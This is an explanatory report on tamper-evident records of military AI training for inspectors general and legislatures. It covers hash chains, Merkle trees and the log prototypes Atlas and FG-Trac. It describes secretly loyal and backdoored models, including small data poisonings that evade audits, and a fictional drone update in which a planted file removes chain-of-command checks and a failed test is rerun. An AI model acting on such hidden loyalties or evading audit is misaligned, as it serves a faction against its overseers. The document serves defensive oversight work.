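# Tamper-evident records of military AI training for inspectors general and legislatures

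## Why changes to military AI training need a record

A tamper-evident record of military AI training is a proposed safeguard that logs every change to how a military trains its AI models. The log would cover data, code, approvals and test results, and any later alteration or deletion would be detectable. Inspectors general, auditors and legislators could use it to work out who changed a model, when, and how. Civilian software projects already use several of the scheme's parts, but there is no public evidence that any military uses all of them. Most of the detailed discussion concerns the United States and its Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

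Whoever controls a model's training can change how every copy behaves by producing one new file, whereas a commander who wants soldiers to behave differently has to order, persuade or replace them.

### How training sets a model's behaviour

A model of the kind now in military use is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. When a user types a question, a computer runs the text through a long chain of multiplications with those weights to predict the reply one word at a time. Training sets the weights. A program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the wanted one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds of this on an enormous body of text, the model has habits that nobody wrote down. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, contrast this with conventional software, where developers write explicit instructions that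 a colleague can read and a security tool can check. If a model tends to obey lawful orders, that tendency is spread across its weights, and an engineer who opens the file will not find a written instruction to do so.

Initial training produces a general-purpose model, which developers then adjust. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability increasingly come from this later stage. The most common method, fine-tuning, repeats the initial training procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations that show the wanted answers. Trainers can also let the model attempt tasks, score each attempt with a grading rule, and adjust the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Both methods produce a new set of weights, and developers update the model by replacing the old weights on the machines that run it. A small team can do all this for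 a small fraction of the cost of the initial training.

Whoever holds a model's weights can greatly change how often it refuses. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing the weights of one military model raised the share of questions it answered from 3.0% to 69.5% on a 221-question test by US Army veterans. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which wants soldiers to get answers about weapons and tactics, and there is nothing sinister in that aim. The test measured whether the model answered questions, which is very different from whether it would carry out orders.

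A training change is any act that alters a model's learned behaviour or the process that produces it, such as new data, new training code, a fine-tuning run or a new grading rule. For example, a model that controls patrol drones might be trained with a grading rule that rewards it for checking that an order came down the lawful chain of command. Someone with access to the rule could exempt orders from one office and start a training run. By the next morning, every drone that had loaded the new weights would accept that office's orders without checking the chain of command, though the hardware, written doctrine and organisation chart would be unchanged.

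No military has announced a force like that, but the updating is already routine. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Department of Defense's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the department's classified work on Anthropic's models had moved to other vendors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The cause was a dispute over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Changing vendors replaces one set of learned behaviours with another in a single step, and the department made most of this change in well under a year.

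In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the newest models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He asked for rapid model updates at every level and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should clear away "blockers". On alignment, meaning the match between what a model does and what its makers intend, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute, so the board could waive a change record required only by department policy.

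The department also plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in secure data centres, according to a March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* story cited in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Until then, The Decoder noted, models could read classified data but not be trained on it. If the plan goes ahead, some of the most consequential training changes will happen where few outsiders are allowed.

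### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Forethought, a research group that studies the strategic effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even a dictator needs other people to fight, staff the ministries and keep the economy running, and that those people can stall. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their consent. Once machines can fully replace soldiers, a single person might take over a state with no human supporters.

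In an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as mostly a problem of expectations. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each unit tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince every unit that the others have already joined them, which is why they seize radio stations. This is very hard to do in a country like the United States, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be. It is an open question what robots would be loyal to, and Davidson thinks current US law might allow a military to program them simply to follow the commander in chief. He argues that a secretly loyal tenth of an automated force would be enough for a coup if the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

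Several South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Human soldiers do not always stop abuses of power, since Davidson and his co-authors count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by human beings. Still, human soldiers slow a faction down, because it has to win over many people, any of whom may refuse, leak or stall. An automated force would resist in this way only if somebody had trained it to, and whoever controls retraining could remove that training.

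The argument depends on strong assumptions. The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, which it acknowledges was well beyond the systems of April 2025. Two of its three routes to power also require governments and armed forces to hand a great deal of work to such systems. According to the paper, militaries will probably be cautious about doing so, but competition with rivals, or a war, could weaken that caution. Hegseth's memorandum, nine months later, is some evidence that competition can have this effect, though it deals mostly with software that assists people and hardly at all with machines that replace them.

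Of the three routes, open loyalty to a leader requires the least conspiracy. In one of the report's scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a period of tension and have them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Nobody needs to be planning a coup. The harm comes later, when a leader gives an illegal order and the robots obey. A change record would suit this case well because it would show the data and grading rules that set the priority, so an outsider could question them before a crisis.

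*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. It calls that actor the principal. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* makes intent part of the definition, which excludes accidental biases. Secret loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and how much discretion the model has. They range from an ordinary backdoor, where a fixed trigger produces a fixed action, to a model that judges for itself when and how to help its principal. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models available when they wrote lacked the awareness and independence to make such judgments, but that later models might soon have them.

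In laboratory experiments reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned small, openly available models to favour one politician in particular circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Questioning the models exposed the loyalty only when auditors already knew whom it served, and seldom even then. Checking the training data did find the planted examples, though less precisely as their share of the data shrank. This is the best experimental evidence for keeping a record of training instead of relying on tests of the finished model. However, the planted conversations were fairly easy to spot because they encouraged extreme acts, and a careful faction would choose blander material.

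The loyalty could also be introduced long before any military buys the system. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, who could have one generation of AI systems build the loyalty into the next. A record that began at delivery would miss this.

A change record does little against the remaining route, exclusive access, in which a few officials or executives keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or build weapons in secret. They could do this without changing how the military's own models are trained. If they broke into those models and altered the weights, a mismatch with the record might reveal it, but a privately built drone fleet would not appear in any military log.

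### Dual control and its gaps

The usual defence against tampering by one person is dual control, which requires a second person to approve any sensitive change. The best-known military example is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend similar controls for AI developers. Several people would review all the code, separate teams would run separate stages of development, and access to models without guardrails would require more than one person's permission. They add that the controls have to hold against the most senior insiders, who are best placed to demand an exception.

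Dual control over training changes would stop a lone saboteur and catch many honest mistakes. It fails when both approvers belong to the faction, or when a superior orders both of them to sign. The second case is a serious problem in an armed force, where the approvers are subordinates and an order to approve a software update will rarely look unlawful on its face. Dual control also fails when neither approver understands the change. The nuclear rule assumes that each person can recognise a wrong procedure when the other attempts it. Nobody can guarantee that approvers will recognise a wrong change in a large file of training examples, especially when other AI systems wrote the examples and the code.

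A change record would not block any of these three changes, but it would let somebody outside the chain of command review them later. If the approvers colluded, a third person can compare what they signed with the data and code they signed for, provided that they did not also falsify the entry. If the approvers were under orders, the log may contain no trace of the order, but it does preserve two names and a date. That gives an investigator someone to interview, and it gives the approvers a reason to ask for the order in writing. The record probably helps most when nobody understood the change, because the material survives and an examiner with better tools can return to it years later, after the approvers have moved on.

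### Who would look from outside

Whoever later reads the record has to be someone the faction cannot command, but every institution now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. Those institutions have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but little reason to look for loyalty to the executive itself. The think tank therefore wants Congress to create its own evaluator, either inside an existing agency or as a new body.

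Inspectors general are among the US overseers who could read a change record. The Department of Defense's inspector general audits and investigates the department from within, with a large staff, and reports to both the department's head and Congress. The services also have their own inspectors general, who answer to service leaders.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is an audit agency in the legislative branch, so it answers to Congress and not to the president. It examines how federal departments spend money and run programmes, often because a committee has asked it to. Most democracies have a national audit office with a broadly similar job.

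Congressional committees write the laws and budgets for particular departments and question their officials. The main ones for the military are the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees, while two intelligence committees cover the spy agencies. Members of these committees have political authority that auditors lack, but they usually have much less technical knowledge.

None of these overseers now receives anything like a change record. What each may lawfully demand to see is a separate question. The nearest proposals concern how officials use AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas*, for instance, includes comprehensive logs of government AI use, more capacity at GAO to audit national security systems, and automatic alerts to bodies such as congressional committees. Such logs would show what officials asked a model to do, but not how the model came to respond as it did, which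 a change record would show.

Whether a training record would be useful to inspectors general and legislatures depends on four questions. Has anyone removed or rewritten an entry since it was made? Did the data and code in the log actually produce the weights in the field? Can anyone outside the chain of command read the record, given how much of it would be secret, and understand it? And would the prospect of later review change what a faction does, given that it may be able to dismiss the reviewers if it succeeds?

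## What the record would contain

A change record would have four kinds of entry: data, code and settings, approvals, and evaluation results. No military has published a format for one, so the likely fields come from proposals aimed at AI companies, a prototype from Intel, and US government guidance on data security.

Each entry lists the hashes of the files that went into a step and of the files that came out. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a different one. An investigator can therefore match one step's output with the next step's input and work backwards. Whoever makes an entry also adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

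### Data

A data entry would give the file's source, its collection date, its hash on arrival, every filter and transformation applied to it, the hash after each of these, and the signature of the person responsible. The source alone is not enough. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, notes that people edit datasets over time and that earlier versions may become inaccessible.

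In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, Banerjee and Aarne call the middle part of this entry transformation logging. If someone finds poisoned data months later, investigators can use the log to work out which step let it in. An entry should include the hash of the filter program, because an attacker could replace a good filter with one that misses poisoned data. It should also include the number of examples the filter removed, because removing data can do as much harm as adding it. If a filter dropped every example of a model refusing an unlawful order, the remaining file would contain nothing suspicious.

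Much training data now comes from other AI models, and the entry for this synthetic data should name the model that wrote each example. Researchers have found that a model with some trait can write data unrelated to that trait, and that a second model trained on this data picks up the trait anyway. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this effect, called subliminal learning, occurs only when the two models derive from the same base model. A person reading the data would see nothing wrong, so the identity of the model that wrote it may be the only clue. Hohensinner and colleagues add that if nobody knows what the first model trained on, that uncertainty carries over to the second model and adds to the uncertainty about its own training.

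### Code and settings

This entry would name the run's starting weights, the training program and its software libraries, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each weight moves at each adjustment. It would also give the random seed, a number from which the program derives its random choices, such as the order in which it reads the examples.

When a run uses a grading rule, the record should also include that rule. If the grader is itself a model, as it often is, the entry needs the hash of that model's weights and the instructions it followed. A one-line exemption in a grading rule is easier to overlook than a large file of planted examples.

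Two other changes are easy to leave out. Engineers often compress a model's weights to fit on a small computer, such as a drone's. Compression alters the file and therefore its hash, so without an entry for that step, the weights in the field would not match any hash in the log. Operators can also change the standing instructions that a model receives before every task. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could hide a backdoor's trigger in these instructions, so it makes sense to log their hash with each release, even though changing them is not training.

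### Approvals

An approval entry would record who approved the change, their role, when they approved it, and their stated reason. It also has to list the hashes of the exact files they approved. If it identifies the files only as "the March update", people could later dispute which ones were included.

Banerjee and Aarne want deployment logs to record who approved the release, what testing took place, and how the model is meant to behave. Without a record of the intended behavior, testers and auditors cannot tell whether a model is misbehaving. Banerjee and Aarne also want dual control over changes to a dataset, so approvals would begin well before release.

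A military's record would need some fields that a company's might not. It would include the name of any superior who ordered the approval. It would also include refusals, since a faction turned down by one officer can ask another, and waivers, including any that the Department of Defense's monthly board grants.

### Evaluation results

An evaluation entry would identify the weights tested, the test set, the program that ran the test and the person who ran it, and would give the pass mark and the full results. Testers should set the pass mark before they run the test, and the log should show that they did.

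The record has to include failed, abandoned and repeated tests, because otherwise a team can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose an unsafe model passes a test by luck one time in five. Ten independent runs would produce at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An overseer who saw only the pass would think the model was safe, but would not if the record showed all ten attempts.

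### A fictional update to a drone unit

Suppose a model commands a unit of patrol drones, and the unit's engineers want it to cope better when it loses radio contact. They collect reports from exercises, fine-tune the model on them, test the result and load it onto the drones. The evening before the training run, an engineer working for a contractor adds a file to the training data. It contains 300 short exchanges in which the model accepts an order written in a new format. All the orders come from one headquarters office, and the model never checks them against the chain of command.

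If everyone logged their work honestly, the record would look roughly like this. Real hashes are usually 64 characters long, but this example uses four.

| Entry | Kind | What happened | Hashes of inputs | Hash of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data | Data engineer removes duplicates from 13,400 exercise reports, leaving 12,000 | Raw reports 81c2, filter program 5d07 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | Data | Contractor's engineer adds 300 synthetic examples titled "order format fixes" | Model that wrote them 0e6b | c41e |
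| 3 | Approval | Training lead and unit software officer approve the run. Reason: "fewer failures after loss of radio contact" | Data 3fa9 and c41e, program and settings 77b0, old weights a2d5 | None |
| 4 | Code and settings | Training lead runs 1,000 steps of fine-tuning | Old weights a2d5, data 3fa9 and c41e, program and settings 77b0 | New weights e913 |
| 5 | Evaluation | Test officer runs 100 lost-contact scenarios. The model passes 91 and needs 95 | Weights e913, test set 6b38 | Results d250 |
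| 6 | Evaluation | Test officer replaces ten scenarios and repeats the test. The model passes 96 | Weights e913, test set 9ac1 | Results 2f74 |
| 7 | Approval | The same two people approve release to the drones. Reason: "passed lost-contact test" | Weights e913, results 2f74 | None |

Two years later, an investigator takes a drone out of service and hashes its weights. The result is e913, which the log lists as the output of entry 4. That entry names four inputs. One of them, c41e, leads to the contractor's file in entry 2, and from there to the model that wrote it. Another, a2d5, leads to the previous update, and she can trace earlier updates the same way, back to the day the vendor delivered the original model. If the drone's hash had matched no entry, she would know that the weights had come from outside the recorded process.

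Several things in the table are worth asking about. The reason in entry 3 is about radio contact, but one of the approved files is about the format of orders. The model failed its first test and passed after someone changed the questions, and the release approval cites only the pass. None of this proves bad intent. Engineers often make routine corrections to message formats at the last minute, and ten of the scenarios may really have been faulty. But if the log held only the final version and its passing score, nobody would know to ask about any of this.

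Even 300 examples among 12,000 could matter. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The number needed barely changed with the size of the model. A record that logged only large additions of data would therefore miss small ones that could plant a backdoor.

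The example assumes that every entry is true and that none is missing, which is a lot to assume about a faction.

### Atlas, a working prototype

Engineers have already built a small version of this chain. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a prototype, developed mainly at Intel Labs, that records how a model came to be. A small program runs alongside the training software and hashes every file that goes in or comes out. It watches what the software does to those files, including changes to the weights and settings. At the end of each step it produces a signed record, which the system adds to a log that accepts additions only. (The log is a tree of hashes, a structure that exposes later edits.)

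For each input, a record also contains the hash of the earlier record for that input. In the drone example, entry 4 would point to all of entry 2 as well as to its output file. If someone later changed the engineer's name in entry 2, the link would break.

Atlas also has the hardware sign the records. The training software runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that isolates its memory from the rest of the machine and can certify which software is running there. The signing key comes from this environment, so an engineer cannot type a false entry claiming that a different program ran, as he could in an ordinary logbook.

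To check a model, verification software first checks the signatures and compares the file's hash with the known good value in the log. It then confirms that the recorded system and operations were the expected ones. Finally, it follows the chain of records back as far as the user has asked.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on two fine-tuning jobs, one for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and one for a model that ranks search results. Recording the full history slowed training by less than 8%, mostly because of the time spent generating the records. Checking time grew in proportion to the model's size, and reusing earlier checks cut it by up to half. The tests were preliminary, and BERT is tiny by current standards, so the 8% figure may not hold for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

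The prototype's protections are also weakest on graphics chips, where most training of large models takes place. Atlas secures data transfers between the main processor and those chips, but its developers say hardware support for certifying what happens on the chips themselves is still immature. Older supercomputers are another problem because their scheduling software often lacks the monitoring Atlas needs.

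The assumptions about who is honest would worry a military overseer more. Atlas protects against a dishonest computing provider, file host or model maker, but it relies on the honesty of whoever runs the log and whoever does the checking, and it does not address physical attacks on the hardware. In an armed force, one command might own the machines, the building and the log. The records describe files and operations, so separate entries would have to show who approved a change and why.

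### How much to keep

The record needs to include the files themselves, because a hash can prove that a file is the one in the log but can't be used to reconstruct it. If the unit kept c41e and threw away the 300 examples, the investigator would know that somebody had added a file but not what was in it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest write-once storage, meaning drives that can be written to once and then only read, along with copies in distant places and regular rehashing to catch damage or tampering.

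Banerjee and Aarne also describe a much more ambitious record, with a snapshot of training at every step. A snapshot could hold the weights before and after the step, the calculated adjustments, the internal state of the training program, the settings, the random seeds and the batch of data. With this data, an investigator could see when a planted file began to change the model. They concede that storing the snapshots would probably create major bottlenecks, and they call for research on a version that scales.

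By a rough estimate, keeping every intermediate state of a model takes thousands of times more storage than keeping all the text used to train it. Hohensinner and colleagues report that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, one copy takes up two terabytes. If the initial training of such a model took 100,000 steps, a copy of the weights from every step would fill 200,000 terabytes, before counting anything else in the snapshots. By comparison, FineWeb, a public collection of web text with about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), takes up 44 terabytes.

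The drone update would need much less storage. If its model has eight billion weights, one copy takes up 16 gigabytes, and copies from all 1,000 steps would take up 16 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Saving the training program's internal state as well would raise this several times over. A unit could save space by keeping only the old and new weights, the code, the settings and the data, which together take up little more than 32 gigabytes. Adding a snapshot every hundred steps would take about another 160 gigabytes.

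Cost is therefore a poor excuse for not recording fine-tuning in full, and fine-tuning is the method a faction inside a military would most likely use. Cost matters more for initial training, so a realistic record would keep all the data and code, a hash of the weights at each step, and only occasional snapshots of the weights. An investigator could then try to rerun any stretch that looked odd, though the rerun might not give the same weights, because training on large clusters rarely repeats exactly.

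### Current US guidance

The closest thing to an official American specification is the National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with US, British, Australian and New Zealand partners. It recommends tracking the origin of data in a cryptographically signed database, with an append-only ledger that documents every lasting change, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. It also recommends that organisations sign the original version of each dataset and that whoever revises it later personally sign the revision. The advice explicitly covers data for fine-tuning and for training on human feedback.

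Entries 1 and 2 of the drone example would satisfy most of this guidance. Because the guidance concerns data, an organisation that followed all of it would still need its own rules for approvals and failed tests.

NSA's guidance also allows gaps in the record. It recommends an append-only database "where feasible" and accepts that organisations may need to delete old material. It also advises them to wipe drives securely before reusing or retiring them. Wiping is a sensible protection against spies, but it could destroy evidence that an investigator needs ten years later. A military could log each deletion and keep a hash of the deleted data, though the contents would still be gone.

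The guidance on securing AI data is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, only encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review it.

### What the Pentagon records today

No public document shows the Department of Defense keeping anything like the seven entries above. Most of the public evidence concerns simpler kinds of record-keeping, and it is not encouraging.

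The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) is the earliest detailed look, covering AI projects at the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps and at two contractors. Two of the four services and one of the contractors had not set up their systems to generate activity reports, which show who did what on a machine. Without such reports, nobody could say with confidence who had added a file like c41e. The same two services did not review their networks for unusual activity.

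The explanations were fairly ordinary. A Marine Corps office had no full-time system administrator, and its chief analyst told the auditors that he trusted the people on the project. He had also left the master key to the server room on a desk. The Army replied that its project held no classified data and that it had fixed the problems during the audit. The sample was small, and some of the projects used only public data, so the audit is weak evidence of how the department protected its most sensitive systems, even at the time.

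The inspector general also found that the department had no reliable list of its AI projects. One existing list included projects that had already ended. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI, but the project's manager said it was not. The department agreed to create a baseline inventory and review it twice a year. It was also designing a central repository, the Joint Common Foundation, where its components could share source code, models and data. The repository could hold much of what a change record needs, but it was meant to help developers reuse one another's work.

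GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, puts the Defense Department's reported AI uses at 378 as of February 2026. Officials told GAO that the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The department is exempt from the federal requirement to submit an AI inventory, as GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI. Such an inventory would list uses, while a change record would list every update to the models behind them. If each of the 378 uses had its own model and each model changed once a month, the record would list about 4,500 updates a year.

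The department has few staff who might set rules for such a record. Its programme for safe and trustworthy AI, called Responsible AI, belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. GAO found that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts as of February 2026, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were unfinished in April 2026. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing.

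GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI use. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Monitoring outputs is different from recording training, so even the seven may have no log of how their models changed. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. GAO warns that the findings from these ten chosen cases cannot be generalized to the whole department.

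The Air Force said that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). With such a model in the drone example, the chain that runs back through a2d5 would stop at the day of delivery. It would contain a hash of the vendor's weights but nothing about the data or code that produced them. NSA advises buyers to ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. That certificate would add a signature to the first entry, but an investigator would still have no data to examine.

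## How a log is made tamper-evident

Entry 5 in the drone unit's log records that the model passed 91 of 100 lost-contact scenarios, short of the 95 it needed. In an ordinary database, an administrator could delete that row and renumber the rest, and the log would then show only one test, which the model passed. The signatures on the other entries would still be valid, because each one protects only its own entry. The links from outputs to inputs would not reveal the deletion either, because no later step used the failed test's results.

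A tamper-evident log links its entries so that editing or removing any of them changes a fingerprint that someone else may already hold.

### The hash chain

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with inventors' laboratory notebooks. The pages are numbered and sewn in, and the inventor leaves none blank, so it is hard to add or remove a page later without leaving marks. A digital file has no binding, so Haber and Stornetta proposed putting a hash of earlier certificates into each new one.

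In a log, the first fingerprint covers entry 1. Each later fingerprint covers both its own entry and the previous fingerprint. In symbols, c₁ = H(entry 1) and cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ entry n), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end.

Suppose the unit's software officer adds an eighth entry, recording that he loaded the new weights onto the drones. An administrator then changes "91" to "96" in entry 5. The fingerprints below are made up, but real ones would behave the same way.

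| Entry | Fingerprint before the edit | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19b4 | 19b4 |
| 2 | 7e20 | 7e20 |
| 3 | c8d1 | c8d1 |
| 4 | 05fa | 05fa |
| 5 | 93ae | 4b17 |
| 6 | e26c | d803 |
| 7 | 50b9 | 1fe5 |
| 8 | ab37 | 6c92 |

The new fingerprint of entry 5 changes the fingerprint of entry 6, and so on to the end of the log. An inspector who had copied only the last fingerprint, ab37, could tell that something earlier had changed, but not what. To hide the edit, the administrator would need a false entry 5 that also hashes to 93ae. Nobody knows how to find such a match for a full-length hash from SHA-256, the function most of these logs use.

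A military might need its log for decades, and a hash function can become insecure in that time. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but researchers broke it in 2017 by producing different messages with the same hash (*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, 2019). *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) shows how to renew old evidence. Before the old function fails, someone uses a stronger one to hash each document together with its old certificate. The paper also corrects a mistake in the 1991 paper, which had suggested renewing the certificate alone. That would let anyone able to forge matches for the old function substitute a different document. Because renewal requires the original documents, a unit that had deleted its old training files could not renew the evidence about them.

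A chain is also slow to check. To prove that entry 5 belongs to the chain ending in ab37, the operator must supply data for every entry after it. That is easy with eight entries, but Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a chain of 80 million events might need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that it contained a particular event. Their tree-based design needed 3 kilobytes.

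### The Merkle tree

The tree takes its name from Ralph Merkle, who described it in his 1979 doctoral thesis. The software hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains. That last hash is the root. For the eight entries of the drone log, the tree looks like this:

```
                        root
                 /               \
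            h1234                 h5678
           /     \               /     \
        h12       h34         h56       h78
       /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
      h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h5 is the hash of entry 5, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 joined together, and h5678 is the hash of h56 and h78 joined together. Changing a digit in entry 5 would change h5, h56, h5678 and the root, but no other hash.

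The exact rules come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Its original standard was RFC 6962. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the 2021 replacement known as RFC 9162, define the hashes as follows:

- for an entry, H(0 ‖ entry)
- for a pair, H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The 0 and 1 distinguish a hashed entry from a hashed pair. Without them, a dishonest operator could join h5 and h6 and pass off the result as an entry. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the software splits the list at the largest power of two below that number. A log of six entries therefore has a tree of four on the left and a pair on the right.

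The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries and the date. The result, called a signed checkpoint, commits the operator to everything in the log at that moment.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose an auditor holds the signed checkpoint for the eight-entry log, and an engineer gives her a copy of entry 5. To check whether the failed test is in the log, she asks the operator for an inclusion proof and receives three hashes, h6, h78 and h1234. She then does the following.

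1. She hashes her copy of entry 5 to get h5.
2. She joins h5 to h6 and hashes them to get h56.
3. She joins h56 to h78 and hashes them to get h5678.
4. She joins h1234 to h5678 and hashes them to get a root.

If her root equals the one in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log, exactly as she has it and in fifth position. She can confirm this without reading the other seven entries. To fool her, the operator would have to find false hashes that still combine to the signed root, which is as hard as finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the operator can't produce the proof, Laurie and colleagues treat the failure as evidence that the log is misbehaving, at least where the log had signed a promise to include the entry.

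The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, so a log of eight entries needs three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. If the Department of Defense made 4,500 model updates a year and logged seven entries for each, its log would take about 33 years to reach that size.

Inclusion proofs could also make logging hard to avoid. Many browsers reject a website's certificate unless it comes with signed evidence that it was submitted to at least two logs, which pushes the companies that issue certificates to log them. Similarly, a drone's software could reject new weights that lack an inclusion proof for their release entry. This would work only as long as nobody rewrote the software to remove the check.

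### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log at one checkpoint. An overseer who returns after a month also needs a consistency proof, which shows that nobody has rewritten the earlier entries.

Suppose the auditor kept a checkpoint from the evening after entry 6, when the log already held both the failed test and the repeat. Entries 7 and 8 have since arrived, and she has a new checkpoint covering all eight entries. The operator sends her h1234, h56 and h78.

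1. She joins h1234 to h56 and hashes them. The result should be the root for six entries, which she already has.
2. She joins h56 to h78 and hashes them to get h5678.
3. She joins h1234 to h5678 and hashes them. The result should be the root for eight entries.

Because h1234 and h56 appear in both calculations, she can tell that the first six entries are the same in both logs without reading any of them.

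Suppose the administrator had deleted entry 5 and moved the later entries up. The fifth and sixth places would then hold the passing test and the release approval, and their combined hash would differ from h56. The operator would need to send a single value that reproduced the old root in step 1 and the new root in step 3. The old root requires h56, which the new log no longer contains, so any value the operator sent would fail at one of the two steps.

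A consistency proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries contains at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, according to the limit given by Laurie and colleagues. Speed is not a problem either, since Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

### Logging every training example

With proofs this small, a log could hold far more than seven entries per update. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, January 2026) describes FG-Trac, a design that logs what happens to each training example. It records whether an example was used for training or testing, and when. It also calculates a contribution score for pairs of examples. At selected points in training, the software works out which way each example would push the model's weights and multiplies the two directions together, then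 adds up the results. A positive total means that training on one example helped the model with the other.

FG-Trac hashes these records into a Merkle tree and publishes only the root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many parties copy. The records stay with the developer. A military would have little need for the blockchain, since any outside body that reliably stored the roots would be enough.

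Chen and colleagues tested the design on an image classifier and a collection of 60,000 pictures. Each pass through the data took less than 2% longer, and accuracy barely changed (76.2% against 76.4%). After 100 passes the log was about 1.2 gigabytes, or roughly 200 bytes per picture per pass. At that rate, one pass through the drone unit's 12,300 examples would add about 2.5 megabytes. But for a model that diagnoses autism and ADHD from brain scans, each pass took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long. Contribution scores take more computation as the number of weights grows, and these models were tiny, so scoring every example for a model with billions of weights may be impractical. A plain log of which examples the model saw, and when, would take much less computation.

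FG-Trac assumes that the logging software runs as designed. Chen and colleagues say it does not deal with an operator who deliberately bypasses the software or suppresses records before the software commits them to a root.

### What the mathematics leaves open

An operator who deletes an entry can also recompute every hash, sign a new checkpoint and answer every later request with a proof that matches it. Rebuilding a tree of a million entries takes about two million hash calculations, which a laptop can finish in seconds. The deletion can be detected only if somebody outside the operator's control has kept an earlier checkpoint and compares it with the new one.

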